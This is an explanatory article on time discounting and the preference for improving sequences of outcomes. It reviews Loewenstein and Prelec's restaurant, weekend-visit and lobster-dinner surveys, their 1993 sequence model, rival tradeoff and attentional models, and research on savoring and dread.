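# The preference for improving sequences and the standard model of time discounting

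## What does standard discounting predict, and what did people choose?

Time discounting means giving an outcome less weight the longer one has to wait for it. Economists use it to model saving, schooling, addiction and much else, usually assuming that people are impatient and want good things early. That assumption mostly holds for single outcomes. It holds much less well for choices between sequences of outcomes, where many people prefer an improving sequence, one in which the better outcomes come later. In the early 1990s George Loewenstein of Carnegie Mellon University and Drazen Prelec, then at Harvard Business School, studied this preference with a few simple surveys. They argued that no model that adds up separately discounted outcomes can explain the answers.

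In one of their surveys, people imagined a free meal at a fancy French restaurant and chose whether to have it on a Friday one month or two months away. Most chose the earlier date. People also imagined two free meals, one French and one at a local Greek restaurant they liked less, and chose which to have on each Friday. The standard model predicts that anyone who chose the earlier date for the French meal alone would also put it first when there were two meals, but many people put it second.

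### The discounted-utility model

The standard model is discounted utility. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, write its general form as

$$V(X)=\sum_t w_t\,u(x_t)$$

where $X=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ is the sequence, $u(x_t)$ is the utility of what happens in period $t$, and $w_t$ is the weight on that period. Economists normally add two assumptions about the weights. The weights decline, so that earlier utility counts for more; this is impatience, or positive time preference. (Negative time preference is the opposite, more weight on later utility.) And they decline at a constant rate: $w_{t+1}/w_t=\delta$ for every pair of neighbouring periods. The number $\delta$ is the discount factor, the weight on a period's utility relative to the period before. With a monthly $\delta$ of 0.9, utility next month counts for 90% of utility this month, and utility the month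 after that for 81%.

The standard model also assumes additive separability, which means that the choice between two sequences does not depend on what happens in the periods they share. Because the model sums the values of all periods, identical periods add the same amount to both totals and cancel out of the comparison.

Two outcomes are enough to show why the model puts the best first. Call the utility of the French dinner $u(F)$ and that of the Greek dinner $u(G)$, with $u(F)>u(G)$. The value of French-then-Greek minus the value of Greek-then-French is

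$$[w_1u(F)+w_2u(G)]-[w_1u(G)+w_2u(F)]=(w_1-w_2)\,(u(F)-u(G)).$$

Both brackets on the right are positive when the weights decline, so French-then-Greek has the higher total. With utilities of 10 and 4 and weights of 1 and 0.9, the totals are 13.6 for French-then-Greek and 13 for the reverse. In a longer list, swapping any two neighbouring outcomes that have the worse one first raises the total, so the total is highest when the whole list runs from best to worst.

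Loewenstein and Prelec (1991) set out to test this rule in *Negative Time Preference*. It has the odd implication that, for a fixed lifetime total, people should want their standard of living to fall and their health to deteriorate. The rule also favours delaying bad outcomes. *Price Attractiveness and Price Complexity*, a study of why borrowers like level loan payments, notes that discounted utility favours taking small losses first and large ones later.

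The derivation assumed declining weights but not a constant $\delta$, so the survey answers can challenge more than constant discounting. Few economists still defend constant discounting as a description of behaviour. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) notes that a long list of empirical studies has refuted it, and Ericson and Laibson (2018) write in *Intertemporal Choice* that the field now asks which models best explain the departures. But a model that only gives the present extra weight still has declining weights, so it also predicts that people will choose to have the French dinner first.

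### Dinner in one month or two

Loewenstein and Prelec asked 95 Harvard undergraduates three questions and told them to ignore any plans they already had. Asked which free dinner they would prefer, 86% chose the French restaurant over the Greek one. The remaining results cover only these 82 people. When offered a single French dinner, 80% wanted it on a Friday in one month and 20% on a Friday in two months. When offered both dinners, one on each of the same two Fridays, 57% chose to have the Greek dinner first and the French dinner second.

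The share of people postponing the French dinner rose from 20% to 57% in the same group. This shift is the main evidence that people like improvement, because a 57% majority among 82 people is close to an even split and would be weak evidence on its own.

No choice of weights can accommodate someone who gave both of the majority answers. Count an ordinary evening as zero utility. Wanting the lone French dinner in one month means $w_1u(F)>w_2u(F)$, so $w_1>w_2$. Putting the French dinner second in the pair means

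$$w_1u(G)+w_2u(F)>w_1u(F)+w_2u(G),$$

which rearranges to $(w_2-w_1)(u(F)-u(G))>0$. Since this person has already said that the French dinner is the better one, $w_2>w_1$. The two inequalities contradict each other whether the weights decline, rise or jump about.

Loewenstein and Prelec give only the totals for each question, but we can use them to calculate the minimum number of people who wanted the single dinner early but put it late in the pair. Since 80% made the first choice and 57% made the second, at least 80 + 57 − 100 = 37% made both, or about 30 of the 82. At most 57% could have made both. So at least 46% (37/80) of those who wanted the single dinner early reversed their preference, but we can't tell from the totals whether most of them did.

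Loewenstein and Prelec observed the same pattern when they replaced the Greek restaurant with "dinner at home". This helps answer a possible defence of discounted utility, which is that the Greek meal changes the French one. A fancy dinner might taste better after a plain one, in which case people would be responding sensibly to a real difference between the two orders. But most people eat at home on most nights anyway, so a French dinner in one month already implies an ordinary dinner on the other Friday. Mentioning the dinner at home adds almost nothing to the options and only reminds people that they are choosing between two series of evenings. Loewenstein and Prelec argue that presenting outcomes as parts of one series, which is called the sequence frame, itself moves people towards the improving order. They give no percentages for the home version, although it is the cleaner test of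 the two.

### The aunt and the friends

If the frame matters, weakening it should make people impatient again. Loewenstein and Prelec tested this with 48 visitors to the Museum of Science and Industry in Chicago. The visitors imagined two weekend trips to a city where they had once lived. They would spend one weekend with "an irritating, abrasive aunt who is a horrendous cook" and the other with former work associates whom they liked a lot. Each visitor chose the order of the weekends three times, with different dates each time.

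| Dates of the two weekends | Aunt first | Friends first |
|---|---|---|
| This weekend and next weekend | 43 (90%) | 5 (10%) |
| This weekend and 26 weeks from now | 25 (52%) | 23 (48%) |
| 26 weeks and 27 weeks from now | 40 (83%) | 8 (17%) |

If weights decline over time, people should put the friends first in every row. Negative time preference, with weights that rise over time, doesn't explain the choices either. Someone who would put the aunt first on any two neighbouring weekends must give each week more weight than the week before, so that $w_0<w_1<\dots<w_{26}$, and must therefore put the aunt first across the half-year gap as well. Any mix of people with rising and declining weights should produce the same share choosing "aunt first" in all three rows, apart from noise, but the share drops from 90% to 52% and then recovers to 83%.

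Loewenstein and Prelec put the point more strongly. They claim that the three majority answers cannot come from one set of weights, because the half-year question implies $w_0>w_{26}$. Their own counts don't support that version, since 25 of the 48 visitors put the aunt first there too, and three majorities for "aunt first" are compatible with steadily rising weights. The inconsistency belongs to individuals. Add up the 43 and the 40 who put the aunt first on adjacent weekends and the 23 who put the friends first across the long gap, and the total is 106 answers. If nobody had given all three of these answers, 48 people could have supplied at most 96. So at least ten visitors gave all three, and neither steadily rising nor steadily falling weights can describe them. (Weights that rise this week, fall somewhere in the following months and rise again in week 26 would technically do it. The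 authors set this aside by assuming that the weekends in between work like the ones they asked about, which seems safe enough.)

Loewenstein and Prelec call the pattern the "magnet effect", because two magnets far apart barely interact but can flip each other round when close together. They explain it by proposing that people apply negative time preference selectively, to events that they see as one meaningful series with a beginning and an end. How readily people see a series that way depends on its "integrity", the extent to which the events are similar in type, come at regular intervals and are not too far apart. Two adjacent weekends make a small but coherent series, but when the weekends are half a year apart, people fall back on judging each visit separately and impatience has more influence. Loewenstein and Prelec also suggest that a long wait before the series begins slightly weakens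 its integrity, which would explain why the figure was 83% rather than 90%, but that difference is three people.

An old argument for positive time preference is that if people gave more weight to later utility in all their choices, they would cut their present consumption sharply, especially since savings earn interest, and nobody observes them doing this. Loewenstein and Prelec's view also explains this observation, because they hold that the preference for improvement applies only when people see a choice as part of a series, and people don't see most everyday spending decisions that way.

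The aunt experiment didn't ask when people would schedule the aunt's visit if it were the only one. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, observe that the 90% clearly wanted to get her visit over with, and might have wanted the same in that case. The survey answers still count against discounted utility, which recommends putting her off, but they don't show that seeing the two visits as a sequence made any difference. The variation in dates doesn't show this either, because people might hurry an unpleasant visit by a week and be undecided about hurrying it by six months, whether or not they also had a visit with friends to schedule.

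This objection doesn't apply to the dinner experiment, because the same 82 people first said when they wanted the French dinner by itself. The dinners are therefore the main evidence that presenting options as a sequence changes preferences. The aunt scenario also suggests how spacing might matter.

### Repeating the questions, and trying real rewards

The pattern in the aunt question replicates. Castillo, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Save the Best for Last I*, gave college students a version of the question in an online survey, and again fewer people saved the best for last as the interval between the activities grew. They also varied the length of the list from three to eight activities and found that longer lists produced fewer perfectly improving orders. Some of that drop occurs because the number of possible orders rises from 6 for three activities to 40,320 for eight, so a person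 with a moderate preference for improvement will choose the one perfectly improving order far less often in the longer list.

People's preferred order also depends on what they are ordering. In a further survey of 192 students, Castillo and colleagues asked about noxious stimuli, food, exercise, schoolwork and leisure. A smaller share saved the best for last than in earlier studies, and the share was highest for noxious stimuli and food. In *Estimating Time Preferences for Leisure*, Luchini and Prati (2021) found a similar split in a laboratory experiment that followed participants over time, in which most people wanted money early but chose to delay leisure. A single rate of time preference per person, applied to everything, does not fit these results well.

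All the survey answers so far were hypothetical. Castillo, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Save the best for last II*, compared hypothetical with real outcomes and found that students ranked them in nearly the same way. But the sequences the students built, which are what matters here, varied more than their rankings did. The comparison also involved only eight students, according to *Save the Best for Last* (Castillo, 2020), the dissertation behind both papers. Castillo and colleagues also tested four preschoolers. Two saved the best for last with academic tasks, and none did with leisure items; the children mostly mixed activities they liked more with those they liked less. Castillo also found that one of four people with intellectual and developmental disabilities saved the best for last when choosing between foods and toys.

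The most direct challenge comes from an experiment in which people repeatedly experienced the results of their choices. In *Saving the Best for Last?*, Andrade and Hackenberg (2012) gave pigeons and humans repeated choices between series of four tokens. A pigeon could exchange each token for a few seconds of grain, and a human could exchange it for about 30 seconds of a television show. The series were equally long and differed only in when the tokens arrived. For the pigeons, tokens in the "worsening" series arrived after 5, 15, 30 and 60 seconds, with the gaps growing. In the "improving" series they arrived after 30, 45, 55 and 60 seconds, with the gaps shrinking. A third series spaced them evenly. The human timings were twice as long.

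Andrade and Hackenberg took their prediction from a discounting formula that is common in animal research,

$$V=\sum_i \frac{A}{1+kD_i},$$

in which $A$ is the value of one reward, $D_i$ is the delay to reward $i$, and $k$ sets how steeply value falls with delay. Like discounted utility, it adds up the rewards separately. With $A$ and $k$ both set to 1, as the authors set them, the pigeons' worsening series is worth about 0.28 and the improving series about 0.09.

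The choices matched the discounting formula's prediction. When the subjects could exchange each token immediately, the four pigeons preferred the worsening series to the improving one in all eight tests, and the human participants did so in five of six. However, two of the four people preferred the improving series to the evenly spaced one. The same four people later filled in a questionnaire that included the aunt question for adjacent weekends, and there they favoured the improving order, as the museum visitors had.

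The same people can thus make opposite choices on paper and in front of a screen, but this doesn't show that their paper answers are false. Andrade and Hackenberg recruited 11 people. Five failed a preliminary test that admitted only those who strongly preferred a video clip after 5 seconds to the same clip after 30, and two more left before the main experiment. The remaining four were therefore selected for impatience about video clips. "Improving" also had an unusual meaning here, since the clips came closer together but did not get better. No token in the improving series arrived earlier than its counterpart in the worsening one. A participant who just wanted the first clip soon would pick the worsening series without thinking of the four clips as a series that gets worse.

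Andrade and Hackenberg acknowledge several of these differences, along with the small sample. Their procedure differed from the surveys in many ways at once, with real rewards, repeated choices, and value that depended on delay alone, so we can't tell from the result which difference mattered. One possibility they raise is that a question about coming weekends encourages people to look further ahead than a choice among clips that all arrive within a few minutes.

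## How did Loewenstein and Prelec model the value of a whole sequence?

Loewenstein and Prelec also studied how people arrange good outcomes over a longer interval, and concluded that people prefer to spread them out evenly. Their model of sequences combines this preference for spreading with the preference for improvement.

### Lobster on the third weekend

The main evidence for spreading comes from 37 Yale undergraduates who planned dinners for three weekends. In the first question, they could have a fancy French dinner on the first or the second weekend, and would eat at home on the other two. Loewenstein and Prelec report that 84% chose the second weekend. The second question was the same, except that both options now included a fancy lobster dinner on the third weekend. Only 46% chose the second weekend for the French dinner in that case.

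Additive separability rules this out. Within each question, the third weekend is the same in both options, so anyone who delayed the French dinner in one question should delay it in the other. The percentages correspond to 31 and 17 students, so at least 14 of the 37 switched. Presenting the options as sequences can't explain the switch, because both questions listed all three weekends.

Loewenstein and Prelec's explanation is that people want the good dinners to cover the interval. If the French dinner is the only treat, it does this best in the middle. If there is also a lobster dinner at the end, having the French dinner on the first weekend spaces the two out, while having it on the second puts them close together.

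Loewenstein and Prelec also tested a simpler theory, that people care only about the change from each weekend to the next. A dislike of drops can't explain the earlier answers. French-home-lobster contains a drop and home-French-lobster doesn't, so adding the lobster should have made people keener to delay the French dinner. A taste for variety does fit the answers. To test it, Loewenstein and Prelec inserted an extra weekend at home after each of the first two weekends and asked 51 museum visitors. The French dinner was now on the first or third weekend, and any lobster dinner was on the fifth. The results hardly changed, with 88% delaying the French dinner without the lobster and about half delaying it with the lobster. In this version the fourth weekend is always at home, so replacing a fifth weekend at home with lobster produces the same week-to-week change in both options. A theory based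 only on neighbouring weekends therefore can't explain why the lobster affects the choice.

People's idea of the interval matters too. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 101 museum visitors when they would use two coupons for fancy dinners. One group had no time limit, another had four months and the third had two years.

| Time limit | First dinner, median wait | Second dinner, median wait |
|---|---|---|
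| None | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Four months | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Two years | 4 weeks | 26 weeks |

People planned later dinners with the two-year limit than with no limit. A limit only removes options, so it should have brought forward the dinners of people who would otherwise have waited longer and left everyone else's plans unchanged. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people without a limit had a shorter interval in mind, perhaps about four months, and that the explicit two years lengthened it. Spreading the dinners out can't have been the only motive, because the most even arrangement over two years puts them at about weeks 26 and 78, and the medians were weeks 4 and 26. They might also have taken the limit as a hint about how long people normally keep such coupons.

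### Improvement and spreading in one formula

The 1993 model compares each sequence with an even spread of the same total utility. For a sequence of $n$ periods, define

$$d_t=\frac{t}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i-\sum_{i=1}^{t}u_i.$$

The first term is the utility that an even spread would have delivered by the end of period $t$, and the second is the utility that the sequence has actually delivered by then. If $d_t$ is positive, the sequence is behind the even pace and the better part is still to come. The value of the sequence is

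$$V=\sum_t u_t+\beta\sum_t d_t+\sigma\sum_t |d_t|.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ measures the taste for improvement and is positive for people who like it. The coefficient $\sigma$ multiplies the total distance from the even pace, in either direction, so it is negative for people who like spreading.

Loewenstein and Prelec derive the improvement term, $\sum d_t$, from anticipation and memory. A treat on day four of five gives three days of anticipation and one day of memory, and the term is half the difference between the two, summed over all outcomes. With three periods it equals $u_3-u_1$. On its own, the improvement term gives later periods steadily larger weights, which is still additively separable, so only the $\sigma$ term can explain the lobster answers.

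Both terms depend on the overall shape of the sequence. The series (0,1,0,1,0,1,0) counts as better spread than (0,0,1,1,1,0,0), even though it has more ups and downs, because its total distance from the even pace is 1.7 rather than 3.1.

To apply the formula to the lobster question, Loewenstein and Prelec set the utility of a dinner at home to 0, of the French dinner to 1 and of the lobster dinner to 2. The final $d_t$ is always zero because both running totals end at the same value.

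| Sequence | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, home, home (1,0,0) | −2/3 | −1/3 | $1-\beta+\sigma$ |
| Home, French, home (0,1,0) | 1/3 | −1/3 | $1+\tfrac{2}{3}\sigma$ |
| French, home, lobster (1,0,2) | 0 | 1 | $3+\beta+\sigma$ |
| Home, French, lobster (0,1,2) | 1 | 1 | $3+2\beta+2\sigma$ |

Without the lobster, delaying the French dinner is better whenever $\beta>\sigma/3$, which holds for anyone who likes both improvement and spreading. With the lobster, having the French dinner first is better only if $\beta+\sigma<0$, which means the taste for spreading ($-\sigma$) is stronger than the taste for improvement ($\beta$).

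This conflicts with what Loewenstein and Prelec expect of most people. They treat the even pace as a reference point, the level against which people judge gains and losses. In their formula, $\beta+\sigma$ is the reward for being behind the even pace, with better things to come, and $\beta-\sigma$ is the penalty for being ahead of it. They expect loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, to make the penalty larger than the reward. But they also expect the reward to be positive, which requires $\beta>-\sigma$. Someone who fits both expectations would delay the French dinner in both questions. The model can therefore produce either the lobster switch or the loss-averse taste for improvement, but not both in the same person.

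Changing the lobster's utility doesn't loosen the condition, which stays the same for utilities above 2 and gets stricter for those below 2. In their 1991 paper, Loewenstein and Prelec gave both restaurant dinners a utility of 1, which requires $-\sigma$ to be more than three times $\beta$.

### Adding a discount function

The simple formula accounts for the order of events but not the length of time between them. The general version multiplies each period's weight, and its $\sigma$, by a discount function that depends on the actual delay. Researchers can estimate this function from choices about single outcomes. Improvement still depends on position in the series, so it counts the same whether the second event comes a week or half a year after the first, but discounting grows with the gap.

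Suppose the preference for improvement alone gives the first of two events a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 1.2. If a one-week delay multiplies the second weight by 0.98, it is about 1.18, which is still larger than the first. If a 26-week delay multiplies it by 0.8, it falls to 0.96, so the person should put the better event first. This is how the model accounts for the aunt experiment, in which far fewer people saved the pleasant weekend for last when the gap was long. When a closely spaced series starts near the present, where discounting is steepest, the weights can be U-shaped, with the middle periods counting least.

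Discounting also loosens the condition for the lobster switch, because it offsets part of the taste for improvement. Someone with $\beta>-\sigma$ could still switch if they discounted steeply enough over a single week.

### Rating thirty orders of five weekends

Loewenstein and Prelec tested the simple formula in two studies. In the first, 52 museum visitors imagined one very enjoyable weekend, two moderately enjoyable ones and two boring ones. Each visitor rated all 30 possible orders of these weekends from 1 to 10. The researchers then estimated $\beta$ and $\sigma$ separately for each visitor.

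$\beta$ was positive for 77% of the visitors and $\sigma$ was negative for 67%. The predicted combination, $\beta>-\sigma>0$, described 22 people, or 42%, compared with about one in eight expected by chance. In the simple model, only people who like both improvement and spreading, but care more about spreading, would make the lobster switch. At most 13 visitors, about a quarter, fit that description, whereas at least 14 of the 37 Yale students (38%) switched. The samples and the outcomes differed, so the gap is only a hint that the model leaves out something about the dinners.

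The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with people's ratings when the utility of a moderately enjoyable weekend was fixed halfway between the other two. The correlation for discounted utility was 0.38 when the discount factor could take any value, and 65% of the visitors then had a factor above 1, meaning that later weekends counted for more. Requiring a factor of 1 or less, as economists normally do, cut the correlation to 0.08. The two models have the same number of free parameters, so extra flexibility doesn't explain the difference in fit.

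Some of the average ratings are more informative than the correlations. In the table, 2 stands for the very enjoyable weekend and 0 for a boring one.

| Order of weekends | Average rating | Model's average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,1,0,2) | 7.32 | 5.96 |
| (0,0,1,1,2) | 6.11 | 6.14 |
| (2,1,1,0,0) | 3.32 | 3.38 |

People clearly disliked the steadily falling order. The fitted model ranked the steadily rising order highest, but people's favourite was an alternating order that starts fairly well and ends with the best weekend. The model also overrated every order with two boring weekends in a row. Loewenstein and Prelec take this to mean that neighbouring periods matter in a way that their measure of spreading misses. This is consistent with the five-weekend lobster question, which showed only that neighbouring periods can't be the whole explanation.

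All 30 orders contained the same five weekends, so the first study couldn't test separability directly. The second study, with 57 visitors, added a "rich" set of sequences, each containing two very enjoyable weekends and only one boring one. Loewenstein and Prelec could compare sequences that differed in a single weekend. If someone ranks (1,0,0,1,2) above (2,0,0,1,1), separability implies they should also rank (1,0,2,1,2) above (2,0,2,1,1), because only the shared third weekend has changed.

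The rankings often shifted. Ending with a very enjoyable weekend instead of a boring one improved the relative rank of a series that began (2,1,1,0) and lowered that of one that began (1,1,0,2). The model correctly predicted the sign of 29 of 36 such differences in average rank, including 13 of the 14 that were statistically significant. Tests rejected separability for the second, third, fourth and fifth weekends, but not for the first.

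The second study also tested a more surprising implication of the model. If you swap the boring and very enjoyable weekends in any sequence from the original set and then reverse the order, the new sequence should get the same rating within the rich set as the old one got within its own set. The average ratings of the 18 pairs had a correlation of 0.92. The estimates for individuals were less stable, with correlations between the two sets of 0.64 for $\beta$ and 0.44 for $\sigma$. All the outcomes in both studies were pleasant or neutral, so the results don't show whether the model works for losses.

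### A rival model built on money

Daniel Read and Marc Scholten developed a competing account from choices about money. *Tradeoffs Between Sequences* (2012) proposes that people treat a series of two payments roughly as one payment of the total amount at an average delay. For example, "$500 today and $30 in 2 months" might feel like $530 in two weeks. Their account keeps the 1993 model's preference for spreading but drops its preference for improvement.

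One of their experiments found a violation of separability that the 1993 model doesn't predict. Of 132 online participants, 20% chose $400 in 50 weeks over $300 today. When both options also included $350 in four weeks, 27% chose the option with the $400. They picked $350 because it is halfway between the other amounts, so adding it gives neither option an advantage in improvement or spreading. In their model, the extra payment brings the average delays of the two options closer together. The effect is small, and the reported test statistic (3.86) gives a p-value just below the usual 5% threshold, although the paper prints a much stronger significance level.

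The later version by Scholten, Read and Sanborn (2016), in *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, replaces the average delay with what they call the duration of utility accumulation. It weights each payment date by all the utility received up to that date:

$$\hat t=\frac{\sum_j U_j\,t_j}{\sum_j U_j},\qquad U_j=\sum_{k\le j}u(x_k).$$

People then weigh the difference in total utility between two options against the difference in duration, which is multiplied by a number for their impatience. For example, one option might pay $500 in one year and $500 in three years, and the other $1,000 in two years. The weights on years one and three are 500 and 1,000, a ratio of 1 to 2, so the duration of the split payment is (1 × 1 + 2 × 3)/3, or 2.33 years. The single payment has the advantage because its duration is only two years. In surveys, 71% of 429 Americans and 79% of 321 Britons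 chose a single payment of this kind. The split payment is worth more at any interest rate other than zero. It is also better spread, so the preference for spreading can't explain these choices.

Scholten and colleagues then fitted several models to individual people's choices among payment plans. They started with equal odds for each model and calculated its probability given each person's answers. The tradeoff model's probability averaged 0.54 and 0.53 in two experiments with hypothetical money. In a third experiment, students had a one-in-forty chance of receiving one of their choices as campus credit, and the tradeoff model's average fell to 0.36, against 0.29 for discounted utility. Two variants of the 1993 model, which differ in whether people fill in unstated zeros, averaged a combined 0.35. When they added a model of pure guessing, it came second in both experiments with hypothetical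 money.

This is decent evidence about payments with no stated purpose, but the 1993 model was built for dinners and weekends, which nobody rated in these experiments. The estimates suggest that the people whom the model described best disliked improvement but liked spreading. So the preference for improvement was the main part of the model that failed to carry over to money.

Scholten, Walters and colleagues (2024) reused the spreading half of Loewenstein and Prelec's model in *The Unified Tradeoff Model*, partly to explain what happens when $500 moves from the start of both options to the end. With the $500 at the start, people choose between "$510 today" and "$500 today and $30 in two months". With it at the end, they choose between "$10 today and $500 in two months" and "$530 in two months". Waiting earns $20 in both cases, but people are less willing to wait in the second, where waiting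 means giving up the more evenly spread plan, than in the first, where it means choosing it. The new model also includes "time bias", a fixed reaction to having to wait, however long the wait is.

In a study of 713 British residents, Scholten and colleagues asked participants to choose between paying £400 in two years and paying £200 in each of years one and three. Among people who consistently liked to postpone payments, 80% chose to split the bill, compared with 44% of those who liked to get payments over with. When the amounts doubled, the share who split the bill in the latter group rose to 60%. Scholten and colleagues had predicted this rise, because the advantage of spreading payments grows with their size.

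### When more money makes an option less attractive

One payment plan dominates another if it has paid at least as much by every date and more by some date. Scholten and Read reported in 2014 that small additions can push people towards the dominated plan, even though choosing it looks like a mistake. Fewer people chose £75 today over £100 in a year when the £75 came with another £5 in a year, and more people chose the £100 when they had to pay £5 today to get it. Scholten and Read explained both results by a preference for improvement, since £75 followed by £5 is a falling series and a £5 fee followed by £100 is a rising one.

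Later experiments with Chinese students challenged this explanation by adding money in a way that made the series rise. When students chose between 200 yuan in 26 weeks and 300 yuan in 52 weeks, 82% chose the 200. Adding 5 yuan in week 25 to the 200-yuan option increased its total and made it an improving sequence, yet the share choosing it fell to 48.5%. One suggestion is that any extra payment draws attention to amounts and away from delays, which would favor the larger, later option. The experiments didn't test this directly.

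The 2016 tradeoff model explains only some of these results. If we use the amounts as utilities, adding £5 in a year raises the duration of the £75 option from zero to about half a year, and this longer duration can easily outweigh the extra £5. But adding 5 yuan in week 25 slightly shortens the duration of the 200-yuan option and raises its total, so the model predicts that more people will choose it.

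Attention is the central idea of a newer formula by Wang (2025), in *An Attentional Model of Time Discounting*. The value of a sequence is still a weighted sum of utilities, but the weights depend on all the rewards in it:

$$w_t=\frac{d_t\,e^{u(s_t)/\lambda}}{\sum_\tau d_\tau\,e^{u(s_\tau)/\lambda}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the reward in period $t$, and $d_t$ is an ordinary discount weight, unrelated to the $d_t$ of the 1993 model. The smaller the parameter $\lambda$, the more strongly large rewards draw attention. The attention weights always add up to one, so a longer sequence leaves less attention for each reward. Adding a tiny reward at the end therefore lowers the value of the sequence, which is how Wang explains cases like the extra £5. The same mechanism also explains the hidden-zero effect, in which people like an option less when told explicitly that it pays nothing at some later date.

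Because total attention is fixed, £100 a month is worth the same however many months it lasts, which is odd. The formula doesn't explain the preference for improvement either. If the ordinary discount weights decline, moving the larger of two rewards to the earlier date always raises the value of the sequence. Someone who followed the formula would have the French dinner on the first of the three weekends and eat at home on the other two, but only 16% of the Yale students chose this.

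## Why would people want outcomes to improve?

The coefficient $\beta$ in the 1993 model measures how much someone likes improvement but doesn't explain why. Loewenstein and Prelec think there are several causes. People enjoy looking forward to good things and dislike waiting for bad ones. They also get used to what they have and dislike losing it, and they may give extra weight to how a sequence ends. People may also expect an improving series to keep improving. It matters which of these is right, because some apply to single events as well as sequences, and some would make an improving sequence attractive without making it better to live through.

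### A kiss in three days

Savoring is the pleasure of expecting a good event, and dread is the displeasure of expecting a bad one. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, added both to the standard model. He also asked 30 undergraduates the most they would pay now to obtain or avoid various outcomes, either immediately or after one of five delays. The outcomes included a kiss from a movie star of their choice and a non-lethal electric shock. The table gives the average amounts as multiples of what people would pay when the outcome was immediate.

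| Delay | Getting the kiss | Avoiding the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 24 hours | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| 3 days | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| 1 year | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 years | 0.64 | 1.84 |

Under discounted utility, both columns should fall steadily from 1. The amounts people would pay to gain $4, or to avoid losing $4 or $1,000, did fall with delay. The kiss results are imprecise, since the standard error of the 1.78 figure is 0.49. They are also averages of individual ratios, so a few people who would pay far more for a later kiss could account for much of the peak.

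A second survey gives better evidence of dread. Loewenstein asked 37 people how much they would need, paid immediately, to clean 100 hamster cages at some later date. They wanted $30 on average to do it within a week and $37 to do it in a year, and only two people asked for less for the later date. (Some of them may have been charging for the commitment rather than the dread.)

In the 1987 model, an event begins after some delay and lasts for a time $L$. Until it begins, the person gets some utility at every moment from anticipating it, and this utility grows as the event gets closer. The model then discounts everything, including the anticipation, at an ordinary rate $r$. Let $\alpha$ stand for how vividly the person imagines the event and $\varphi$ for how quickly anticipation fades with distance. Putting off a good event slightly is worthwhile if

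$$\frac{\alpha}{\varphi}\left(1-e^{-\varphi L}\right)>1-e^{-rL}.$$

The left side is the anticipation gained by waiting and the right side is the value lost. For a very brief event the condition reduces to $\alpha>r$. For an event that lasts indefinitely it becomes $\alpha>\varphi$, which is harder to meet because Loewenstein assumes $\varphi$ is larger than $r$. The model therefore predicts that people will put off pleasures that are brief and easy to imagine, such as a kiss. It also predicts that they will get brief, vivid pains over with quickly but put off lasting harms, such as losing a leg.

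A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how the hump arises. Suppose an event is worth 1 now, the discount factor is 0.95 per period, and anticipation is worth 0.15 one period before the event, halving with each additional period of distance. If the event is one period away, its value today is 0.95 + 0.15 = 1.10. If it is two periods away, the event itself contributes 0.90, today's anticipation 0.075 and next period's anticipation, discounted, 0.14, for a total of 1.12. The total falls back to 1.10 at three periods and below 1 at six, so this person would choose to wait two periods. An economist who ignored anticipation would conclude that this person had negative time preference, even though they give less weight to later utility throughout.

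If the event is bad, the same numbers represent disutility. Someone who can postpone it by at most five periods should have it now, but someone who can postpone it further should delay it as long as possible. In Loewenstein's example, people avoid making a dentist appointment until a reminder arrives, then ask for the first one available.

The model also has the awkward implication that after two periods, the person in the illustration faces the same choice again and should want to wait another two. Loewenstein accepts that this happens, for example when children hoard their Halloween candy until it goes stale. But he thinks people usually stick to their plans, because they can't savor an event that they no longer believe will happen.

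### Why savoring can't explain the dinners

Some people wanted the French dinner early when it was the only dinner, but put it second when there was also a Greek one. Savoring can't explain this reversal if all events share the same delay weights. It applies to single events too, so its effect is already part of the weights, like the 1.10 and 1.12 in the illustration, and no set of weights fits both choices.

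One way to explain the reversal is to let the weights differ between events. Suppose the French dinner is worth 10 in one month and 9.8 in two, because savoring makes up for most of the delay. The Greek dinner is less exciting to look forward to, so its value drops from 4 to 3.6. The French dinner on its own is then better early, but Greek-then-French (4 + 9.8 = 13.8) is better than French-then-Greek (10 + 3.6 = 13.6). This explains the choice involving the Greek restaurant but not the version with dinner at home, which produced the same reversal without a second treat whose value could change the ranking.

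Frederick and Loewenstein also say it isn't clear why anticipation should matter more in a sequence. Being reminded of the other evenings might make people think about the wait, but the 1987 model doesn't include this effect.

Savoring better explains the answers to the lobster question, which first appeared in the 1987 paper. Loewenstein assumed that extra pleasure is worth less in a week that is already pleasant. Looking forward to the lobster dinner makes the second week more pleasant than the first, so the French dinner adds more in the first week. This version of the model drops additive separability, because what someone expects later changes the value of what they do now.

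### How strong is dread?

The best large-scale evidence that dread is stronger than savoring comes from Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*. They used 125,026 observations of 13,969 Britons. Every year, participants reported whether they were financially better or worse off than a year earlier, whether they expected to be better or worse off a year later, and how they felt on a 36-point measure of psychological well-being. Dawson and Johnson estimated how each person's well-being differed between years in which they gave different answers about their finances.

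| Financial situation | Worse | Better | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected over the next year | −0.58 | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| Realized over the past year | −1.06 | +0.52 | 2.0 |

A ratio of about two for realized changes is in line with the usual estimates of loss aversion. If dread were stronger than savoring only because losses hurt more than gains please, the ratio for expected changes would also be about two. Dawson and Johnson infer that dread is itself stronger than savoring, by a further factor of about three. They suggest this is because waiting for something good is partly frustrating, while waiting for something bad has no pleasant side.

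I would put little weight on the exact figure of six, because it comes from dividing by a very small number.

The evidence that dread outweighs savoring is much stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio between them. The 95% interval for the effect of expecting to be better off runs from 0.03 to 0.16, and the uncertainty in that estimate alone would allow ratios from under 4 to over 20. The survey also didn't measure how large a change people expected, and low spirits may make people expect the worst. Dawson and Johnson describe their results as correlational.

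Dread can look like negative time preference or like impatience, depending on whether the outcome is certain. It builds up as people wait, so they can reduce it by shortening the wait. If a bad event is certain, the only way to do that is to have it sooner, whereas discounted utility implies that they should put it off. If the outcome is uncertain, they can find out sooner, which looks like ordinary impatience.

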